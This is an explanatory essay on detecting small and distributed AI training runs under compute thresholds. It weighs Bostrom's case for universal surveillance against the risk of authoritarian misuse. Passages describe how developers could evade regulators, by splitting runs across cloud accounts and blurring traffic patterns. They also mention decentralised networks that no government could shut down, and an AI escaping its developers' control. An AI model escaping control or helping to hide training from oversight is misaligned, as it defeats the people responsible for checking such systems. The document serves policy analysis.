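# Detecting small and distributed AI training runs, and the risk that the surveillance becomes a tool of authoritarian rule

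## What has to be detected, and why large training runs are easy to find

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing hardware needed to build it. Software is easy to copy, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs, but training one of the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and a government can count those chips. Several laws and proposals therefore impose duties on training runs above a certain size, or ban them outright. These measures are based on the assumption that any run large enough to be dangerous needs a facility that governments can find.

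That assumption has weakened. If capable models can be trained on a rented rack or a few thousand home computers, a regulator enforcing a limit has to monitor racks and home computers. Nearly all of these belong to people whose activities the limit doesn't cover. Some writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that a dangerous enough technology could justify watching everyone that closely. The political risk is that whoever inherits such a system may find it useful for controlling people rather than AI training.

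### How training works

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text to predict what comes next. Before training, the weights are random. The developer feeds in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next batch of text. A large run processes trillions of tokens this way.

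One chip would need centuries for that, so developers divide the work among many chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a method called data parallelism, in which several copies of the model run at once, each on its own chips with its own share of the text. After each batch the copies pool their updates, because otherwise they would become different models.

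The pooling requires sending a lot of data, because a large model can occupy hundreds of gigabytes. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the exchange takes 1 second, so the chips spend 20% of their time communicating. If the copies are in different cities and connected over the public internet, the exchange takes 60 seconds, and the chips do useful work for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time. This is why developers have packed their chips into single buildings with very fast internal links. Newer low-communication methods let the copies process as many as 500 batches between exchanges, which raises the useful share above 97% in the same example.

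### Measuring the size of a run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the steps above. Making a prediction costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working out the corrections costs roughly twice as much again, so 2 + 4. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the large end, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which for 405 billion parameters implies between 15 and 16 trillion tokens.

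The usual yardstick for these figures is Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, training the 10-billion-parameter model would take nearly two years on one H100, or about six weeks on sixteen. Real runs usually reach less than half the rated speed, so sixteen chips would probably need three or four months.

### Why a large run shows

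According to Kryś and colleagues, the biggest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so a site needs cooling equipment on the same scale. It also needs substations, transmission lines and the permits for them. Rahman, who is otherwise pessimistic about enforcement, thinks data centres of this size cannot be hidden, because anyone with grid data or satellite images can track them.

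Large training runs also need staff. While Meta was training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, nearly eight a day. People have to replace the failed parts, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

The supply chain also makes large training runs easier to find, because few companies design suitable chips and a small number of cloud companies and AI developers own the largest clusters. The ready-made chip options in Rahman's simulator of hidden training runs, for example, come from Nvidia, Google and Huawei. Kryś and colleagues, borrowing a list from Sastry and co-authors, call large-scale computing detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated. "Excludable" means that a seller or a state can refuse someone the chips. It is impossible to withhold a published algorithm in this way, and hard to withhold text from the web.

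All this makes the building visible, but a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. To find out, an inspector needs records or access. This is less of a problem for the largest runs, because the owner is a well-known company and a regulator can write to it and ask.

### Four different things to look for

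Talk of "hidden training" tends to run together four situations that leave quite different traces.

The simplest case is a small run on one cluster. A university group or a start-up trains a model on a few dozen chips and stays below the legal compute threshold because the model needs no more. The developer is hiding nothing, and to an outside observer the run looks like any other job on the same machines. Such runs concern regulators only if models of that size turn out to be dangerous.

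A developer can hide a large run by splitting it across accounts at several cloud companies, running a copy of the model at each and keeping every account below the threshold. This is called compute structuring, after the banking offence of breaking up cash deposits so that each stays under the reporting limit. The chips are in well-known commercial data centres, but no one can see that the accounts belong to the same customer. Kryś and colleagues think that comparing how much data each group of machines sends, and to which internet addresses, might expose the link, but the cloud companies would have to share information about their clients, and the developer can blur the pattern. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and they could have waited longer.

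Kryś and colleagues define distributed training as one operator training one model at several distant sites. The largest companies do this openly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, probably because few places can supply enough electricity to a single site. Rahman cites a study of how large such a network could get, with 23 large data centres, 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and 10 gigawatts in total. Each site would still average more than 400 megawatts, so the network would be no harder to detect by satellite than a single campus. Detection becomes difficult when an operator deliberately keeps each site, or node, small.

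Decentralised training pools hardware from many independent contributors over the internet. Kryś and colleagues define it more strictly, as training with no central coordinating body. They say nobody had fully achieved this by mid-2025, because some organisation still assigned the work or kept track of the machines. Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have already met the looser definition by training models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. It is uncertain how large such a pool could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but Kryś and colleagues warn that its workload is too different from AI training for the figure to apply. Detecting a decentralised run would mean finding many people, most of whom might be contributing only one machine each.

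### What spreading the work out puts at risk

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training because the two use the same technical methods but have different consequences. Distributed training mostly helps large companies get around limits on electrical power. Decentralised training could let a wider group build capable models, and consumer hardware matters more to it than one might expect because of how developers now finish training their models.

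After the main training, a developer typically has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and occasionally updates the weights. There can be a thousand passes of generating text for each update. A machine that only generates attempts needs less memory than one that computes updates, and an ordinary internet connection is enough because it sends back text and scores rather than hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Kryś and colleagues point out that a single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The owner of such a computer could contribute to this stage of a run, but would need more than that one machine to contribute to the main training, which is far more demanding.

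Their other main worry is that governments could lose the ability to shut a model down. Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, running it for many users still takes a data centre, which a government can order to stop. A network of equal members that keeps running when any one of them drops out would have no such place to intervene. This worry applies only to decentralised systems, because a company with five sites can switch off all five.

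They also see benefits in decentralised training. It could take place where private data is stored, so hospitals and car owners would not have to hand over their data, and collectively owned models could be a counterweight to a few very powerful firms. Anyone who wants to suppress decentralised training to prevent one danger has to consider the loss of that counterweight, because an authoritarian government could also use concentrated control over AI.

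I would not rely heavily on any of these risks as forecasts. The paper is a short workshop contribution that describes possibilities, and it leaves the question of how large a decentralised run could feasibly be to later work. It also argues that low-communication methods change where the computing happens without reducing how much computing a model needs, so companies with the most chips should stay ahead.

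### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it exceeds a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then carry out safety evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A provider can contest the presumption by showing what the model can and cannot do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The rules have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

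Few people seem content with the EU's threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

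California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect the following January, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by calling the later part of training something else. The law has a separate category for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and most of its requirements apply to them. A small company with a very large run would therefore face lighter duties. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covers. Amendments replaced that power with a yearly report of recommendations to the legislature,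 according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

Before either of these laws took effect, the federal Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. A draft treaty contains the lowest general limit under discussion. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips).

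| Compute threshold | Rule | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days at full rated speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53; lapsed US order | about 13,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | about 1,300 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty (ban) | about 130 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Lapsed US order, for biological data | about 13 |

The chip counts come from simple division, and a real run would need at least twice as many chips. They still give a fair idea of what an inspector would look for at each level.

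AI developers are now pressing for lower thresholds too. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December, and that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. A lower threshold mostly means more paperwork for a company that reports its own runs, but a regulator trying to catch someone who does not report has to search for a tenth as many chips.

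Training runs of 10^26 FLOP take place at large industrial sites, few enough that one office could probably keep a list of them. A run of 10^24 FLOP fits in a server room, and there are far more of those. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that together draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly the average use of sixteen homes, and a contributor to a decentralised run may have only a good desktop computer. Monitoring smaller runs means watching more places and more people, most of whom will have no interest in building anything dangerous. The questions for any kind of monitoring are how small a run it can detect and how many of these people it must watch to do so.

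## Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon and the case for building surveillance in advance

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that a state might one day be right to watch everyone. The paper is mostly about bombs, germs and the climate, with little about AI. It matters for limits on AI training because it gives reasons to build surveillance before anyone has found the technology that would make it necessary.

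### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck, and could not un-invent one if it did.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would work out the same thing. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some and have to do without the rest.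 Even in the scenario he calls optimistic, Bostrom expects that attackers would destroy many cities, and that the survivors would live with paid informants, police raids on their homes and on-the-spot executions for owning the wrong materials.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

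The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, and he defines it by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

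### Four kinds of vulnerability

Black balls can do their damage in different ways, and watching individuals helps with only some of them.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example | Use of watching individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | Small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Easy nukes | Central |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Doubtful, possibly harmful |
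| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Usually unnecessary, since authorities can punish polluters afterwards |
| Type-0 | Well-meaning people set off a disaster that they did not foresee | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little discussed |

Whether a technology is a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. That might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. If the same group could spend the year making a germ that could kill billions from a single release, that would qualify, because only one such group would have to succeed.

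### Why he turns to policing

Bostrom considers other remedies first. Stopping all technological development would do so much harm that he counts it as an existential catastrophe itself. Slowing particular technologies while speeding up the defences against them can provide more time, but it doesn't help if the defence is never developed.

Changing people's motives would do surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a new technology would need in order to devastate civilisation. It might take one, or a thousand, or a million. If every power of ten is equally likely over a range of k powers of ten, halving the number of attackers lowers the chance that there are enough of them by

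log₁₀(2) / k ≈ 0.3 / k

That comes to 10 percentage points for a range of three powers of ten and 5 points for a range of six.

More specific measures have gaps too. Censorship doesn't stop other people from making the same discovery. Restricting materials works well when they are scarce but fails when they are already widely available. Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die. Bostrom concludes that, for Type-1 vulnerabilities in general, a state would need preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before they carry it out.

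Every state would have to monitor its citizens in this way. If a single misuse of a germ could kill billions, a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to overrule it. This capacity for global governance need not arise by fully legitimate means. For the purposes of his hypothesis, one dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

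In practice, Bostrom would start with narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories. He also suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine. These measures are much more like controls on AI chips and cloud computing than universal surveillance. But he warns that they cover only some of the possible black balls and might work only for a time.

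### The Panopticon and its price

To show what full preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which a guard can see every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or dispatch a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI systems and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways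 a government could use the system.

Encryption would not protect against the tag, because its cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens. The tag could therefore detect a training run on a home computer as well as a bomb in a kitchen, provided the software could recognise them.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1% of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been $1.08 trillion. That is 1.2% of that year's world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), slightly more than he says. His claim holds at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and puts world GDP at about $135 trillion and the share at 0.8%.

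The world has about 8.3 billion people and a GDP of a little over $120 trillion at market rates, so $140 per person now comes to just under 1% of world GDP. But $140 in 2019 had the buying power of about $180 today, which brings the share back to 1.2%. The estimate is about right for the world as a whole, but in a country with output of $700 per person, $140 is a fifth of output. Since the scheme fails if even one state stays out, richer countries would have to pay for poorer ones.

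The $140 is only a supposition, and Bostrom doesn't break it down. The actual cost would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to review each alert and works 1,800 hours a year. If each wearer set off one alert a year, the world would need about 770,000 officers, which would be cheap. At one alert a day, it would need 280 million, and even at $12,000 a year each, their pay would be nearly three times the entire budget.

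False alarms would also send innocent people to prison. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To stay within that ratio, a test that caught every plotter could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in ten thousand, and at that rate about 830,000 innocent people would still be imprisoned.

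### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it would be a poor plan for a government to wait until a black ball appeared before building the system, because a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and the warning might be only hours or days. In his example, a biology laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger seeking page views posts a way for anybody to turn it into a weapon. He also points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war was a real danger but still managed only limited disarmament.

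Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. The state would be able to watch and intercept everyone, but at first it would use this ability far less than it could. This would be enough for his purposes, because the feature of the semi-anarchic condition he wants to remove is the state's lack of capacity.

AI training fits this timing argument only in part. A training run usually takes weeks or months, so a regulator who hears of one has some time to act. The argument applies better to hardware. A newly published method could let people train a dangerous model on chips they already own, and a government that had never recorded who bought those chips could not compile a list in a few days. This is a reason to start a register early, but a much weaker reason to make people wear cameras around their necks.

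### Who might turn the key

Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system on standby already has some of the drawbacks of one in use. He quotes a 2013 passage by Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes, which the authorities switch on only with a warrant and use lawfully for many years. Such cameras would be hard to get rid of, and they would be a powerful tool for any later government that acted out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgement. Bostrom calls this turnkey totalitarianism, a term Americans had already applied to the National Security Agency. It means that a government could use the surveillance system for total political control without building anything more. He writes that creating such a system is a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned".

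His first reply is that good design could reduce the risk. Under structured transparency, several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information their task required. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and also resists misuse to some degree.

Footnote 55 lists ways such a design could still fail. Someone might subvert the project while carrying it out. Bugs or institutional flaws might come to light only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked as intended might inspire others to build surveillance systems without the same democratic safeguards. This last failure is the hardest to prevent, because safeguards in the original system cannot stop another government from building a copy without them.

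Bostrom also argues that a well-meant project begun in calm times might lower the overall risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise rush out in a crisis. That could be true if the system's safeguards held. But in a crisis, a government that already had cameras in every home could suspend the warrant rule much more quickly than it could build a new system.

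Finally, he says that a somewhat higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for the sake of protection against Type-1 threats. Let v be the yearly chance that such a threat appears with too little warning to build anything, and e the chance that the standby system would then prevent the disaster. Let t be the extra yearly chance that someone turns the system to total control. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the system is worth having only if

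v × e > t

Bostrom puts no numbers on any of these, and it's hard to see where anyone would get them. Even small yearly chances become serious for a system that has to stand ready for decades. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 40% chance of happening within fifty years, whether that event is the threat or the abuse of the system.

Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether to build such surveillance. He writes in the policy summary that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which readers could easily take for a recommendation. But he claims only to have found one reason in favour, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because, in his view, they are already well known, and he leaves it to others to weigh them against the benefits.

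### Whether AI training fits the argument

When Bostrom does classify AI, he puts it under Type-2a. A footnote describes a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. He also lists AI among the technologies that might one day tempt states to strike first. Both cases involve powerful organisations rather than individuals with a small number of chips.

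Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help with Type-2a vulnerabilities. The bloodiest wars between states relied on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people, and he finds it just as plausible that stronger policing would make matters worse. He allows that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. His remedy for Type-2a is global governance, including inspections as intrusive as the danger requires. For AI, this mostly means agreements among the few governments that host large data centres.

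Bostrom's case for policing also concerns acts that nearly everyone condemns. More than 99% of people would strongly disapprove of someone blowing up a city, but AI training is a legal business that governments subsidise and universities teach. Perhaps 99% would condemn training a model to kill people, but an inspector who found a running cluster could not see what the training was for. Bostrom says that the feasibility of preventive policing depends partly on whether the police can tell the forbidden act from acts that nobody wants to ban.

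Small runs would count as Type-1 only if they could produce a model that enabled a small team to carry out an attack that kills billions, or almost anyone to carry out an attack on a city. Sixteen H100s running for a year at somewhat less than half their rated speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the limit in the draft treaty. That much compute would have to be enough to train such a model.

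Training would also have to be the difficult step. If an equally dangerous model were already available to download, attackers would use it, and a regulator who watched only for training runs would miss them.

Defences would have to lag behind as well. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that no technology is dangerous purely on its own. How deadly a germ is depends on the immune systems it meets, and fire is less dangerous where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. A small model that could cause havoc today might do much less harm if defenders had far larger ones.

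Control over chips would also have to fail. Bostrom rates restrictions on materials highly when the materials are scarce, and very few suppliers still provide AI chips in large quantities. If ordinary home computers became sufficient for training, restricting chips would largely stop working, and the hardware would be more like the glass and batteries in his example.

All this assumes that somebody wants to cause harm. Many people who worry about advanced AI are more afraid that a system will escape the control of well-meaning developers. Bostrom classes such accidents as Type-0, the limiting case of Type-1 in which nobody has bad intentions. Many more people might cause such an accident than belong to the apocalyptic residual, and some of them are conscientious. A police force that tried to prevent one would spend its time on people who believed they were doing useful research and who had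 the support of friends, employers and voters.

### Other ways to be safe

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but suspects that there are ways out other than total surveillance. He doesn't say what they are, because he isn't yet sure which ideas are most promising. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it, and that the science of the past hundred years is a reason to doubt it. He also notes that neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, since both are about technologies that nobody has invented. A government's main reason for building the system therefore depends on a probability that no one can measure.

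Defensive technology is an obvious alternative to surveillance. Cheap vaccines and good masks could limit the harm from an engineered disease without cameras in people's homes. But if they worked well enough, devastation would no longer be likely by default, so the disease would not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom's definition therefore makes his conclusion hard to refute but less useful to governments, because it implies that policing is necessary where nothing else works without showing how often that will be. Still, defences have to be deployed as well as invented, and a vaccine would have to reach nearly everybody in time to protect against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

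In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", before anyone invents them. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as largely random and that Bostrom's remedies take effect only after a dangerous technology has appeared. Ćirković argues that engineers build new things out of existing ones in steps they can explain, so researchers should be able to map which technologies lead to which others and steer away from the worst. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows how the main groups of parts work together.

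Such a map would be useful even if it were incomplete, but Ćirković concedes that he cannot prove the task is manageable, and he bases his optimism partly on past experts who wrongly called things impossible. The map would also reveal the dangers to anyone who wanted to exploit them. Bostrom warns in a note that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing hazardous information.

### Surveillance as a source of danger

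Ćirković also thinks that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to catch. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and he calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković warns of a vicious circle if surveillance and policing gradually become totalitarian, because they would then radicalise more people and increase the danger they were meant to reduce. He recommends work on deradicalisation and policies that limit totalitarian movements.

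A novel is weak evidence about how many people would react this way, though Ćirković also refers to scholars who have described a morbid drive in totalitarian movements. Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that the effect might be modest. If halving the residual lowers the risk by 5 to 10 percentage points, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much. That would still be a poor result for a programme meant to reduce the risk. In a note, Ćirković defends Bostrom against critics who he thinks have misread him. He says that the measures in Bostrom's paper grow more totalitarian only as the threat grows, and that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

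The state that runs the system could be dangerous too. Bostrom suggests that a world authority that had ordered all states to disarm might keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state broke the ban and built new ones. The authority would then have reason to stay ahead of its subjects and to suppress harmless inventions that might shift power away from it. In another note he imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power. Today revolts and economic collapse usually hold such rulers back, but a centralised AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He adds that they might also give the ruler less reason to kill, but he still classes the scenario as a special case of Type-2a, so surveillance built against one type of vulnerability could help create another.

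The system would have less obvious costs even if nobody abused it. Bostrom thinks people who know they are being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. People often need some privacy before they dare to defend unpopular ideas. If the system seemed to work, governments might also neglect vaccines, shelters and other protection, and its first failure would then do more damage.

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design surveillance that leaves people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", although by "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs only where they are possible. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He says Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about the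 typical citizen. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and no effective competition, and rarely divide the work among people with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it leaves many obvious improvements to try.

The Apple comparison is less reassuring than it looks because, as Nielsen acknowledges, Apple doesn't have power of life and death over its customers, while the Panopticon would have a police force. His comparison between surveillance and efforts to make AI provably safe is stronger. Those efforts protect the public only if the people who build the most powerful systems adopt them. A developer in hiding probably wouldn't, but surveillance would at least cover that person.

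### How long a total regime might last

Accepting some risk of a regime built on surveillance in order to avoid a billion deaths might be defensible if the regime fell after a decade or two. The economist Bryan Caplan examined whether it would in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. According to the chapter's opening, the brutal governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. Most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state.

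Those regimes were mostly short-lived. In extracts he posted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan notes that Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its citizens resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether the regimes were short-lived because of something inherent in totalitarian rule or by lucky accident.

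Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the one before. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve this problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no other countries to compare with. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists further reasons from his chapter why such a regime might last, including better surveillance, control over people's behaviour and leaders who live longer.

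Bostrom's general solution calls for near-perfect surveillance and a power that no country can refuse, two things that worry Caplan. Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by the wrong ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Estimates of how likely this is are rough. In an Econlib post (2008), Caplan repeats his chapter's estimate of a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more. He also says that the book as a whole failed to scare him and that only nuclear war gives him pause. 80,000 Hours considers 5% too high and puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation, though even 1% would be a large risk for something that might never end.

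If Caplan is right about outside comparison, it matters who does the monitoring as well as how much they see. Rival governments that inspect one another's data centres remain rivals, and their citizens can still compare their own country with others. Citizens would lose that comparison under a single world authority that watched every computer.

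## Models already trained over the internet

Home computers would be worth watching only if they could train a dangerous model, and for a long time their internet connections made that impossible. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models over the public internet, in some cases partly on graphics cards in people's homes. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest known run in a data centre.

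### Why home connections were too slow

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by a research institute that tracks AI computing, works through an example. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine sends a 32-bit correction for each parameter after each batch and receives the pooled corrections back. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), so one exchange takes

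2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about 8 days. Repeated 235,000 times, that comes to roughly 5,000 years. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't help, because each of them still has to send the full set of corrections. On the same connection, the largest model that could synchronise within ten minutes would have only about 600 million parameters.

### Sending less, and less often

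The most important change was to let machines work alone for longer. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each of M machines starts from the same weights, θ_start, and trains on its own share of the text for a set number of local steps, ending at slightly different weights, θ_m. Only then do the machines communicate, and they average how far each has moved:

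Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

DiLoCo treats Δ as a direction in which to move the shared model and adds momentum, so the model also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than subtracting Δ from the starting weights, which would just average the copies. The developers found that machines could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

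The updates can also be much smaller. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only the largest corrections. SparseLoCo combines both with local steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software divides the corrections into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The machine stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small corrections still arrive eventually.

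Machines can also keep computing while they communicate. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, splits the model into fragments and synchronises them in turn, which spreads the data transfer over time instead of sending everything at once. Together with local steps and 4-bit numbers, this reduces the bandwidth needed by about 100 times, according to Epoch AI.

With 30 local steps and 146-fold compression, each machine uploads about 4,400 times less than in ordinary training. Downloads shrink less in SparseLoCo because each machine downloads every other machine's update, so the amount it downloads grows with the number of participants. If downloads shrank as much as uploads, the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example would become a little over one year.

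### Splitting the model so that small machines can join

All these methods still need every participant to hold a full copy of the model. This means that small machines limit the model's size, as Fortune (2025) explained in an article on the start-up Pluralis Research. A home graphics card typically has between 8 and 32 gigabytes of memory, while training a 70-billion-parameter model takes many hundreds of gigabytes.

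Pluralis avoids this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The first machine processes some text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Corrections later travel back the same way. Several machines hold each group of layers, so the run continues if one drops out.

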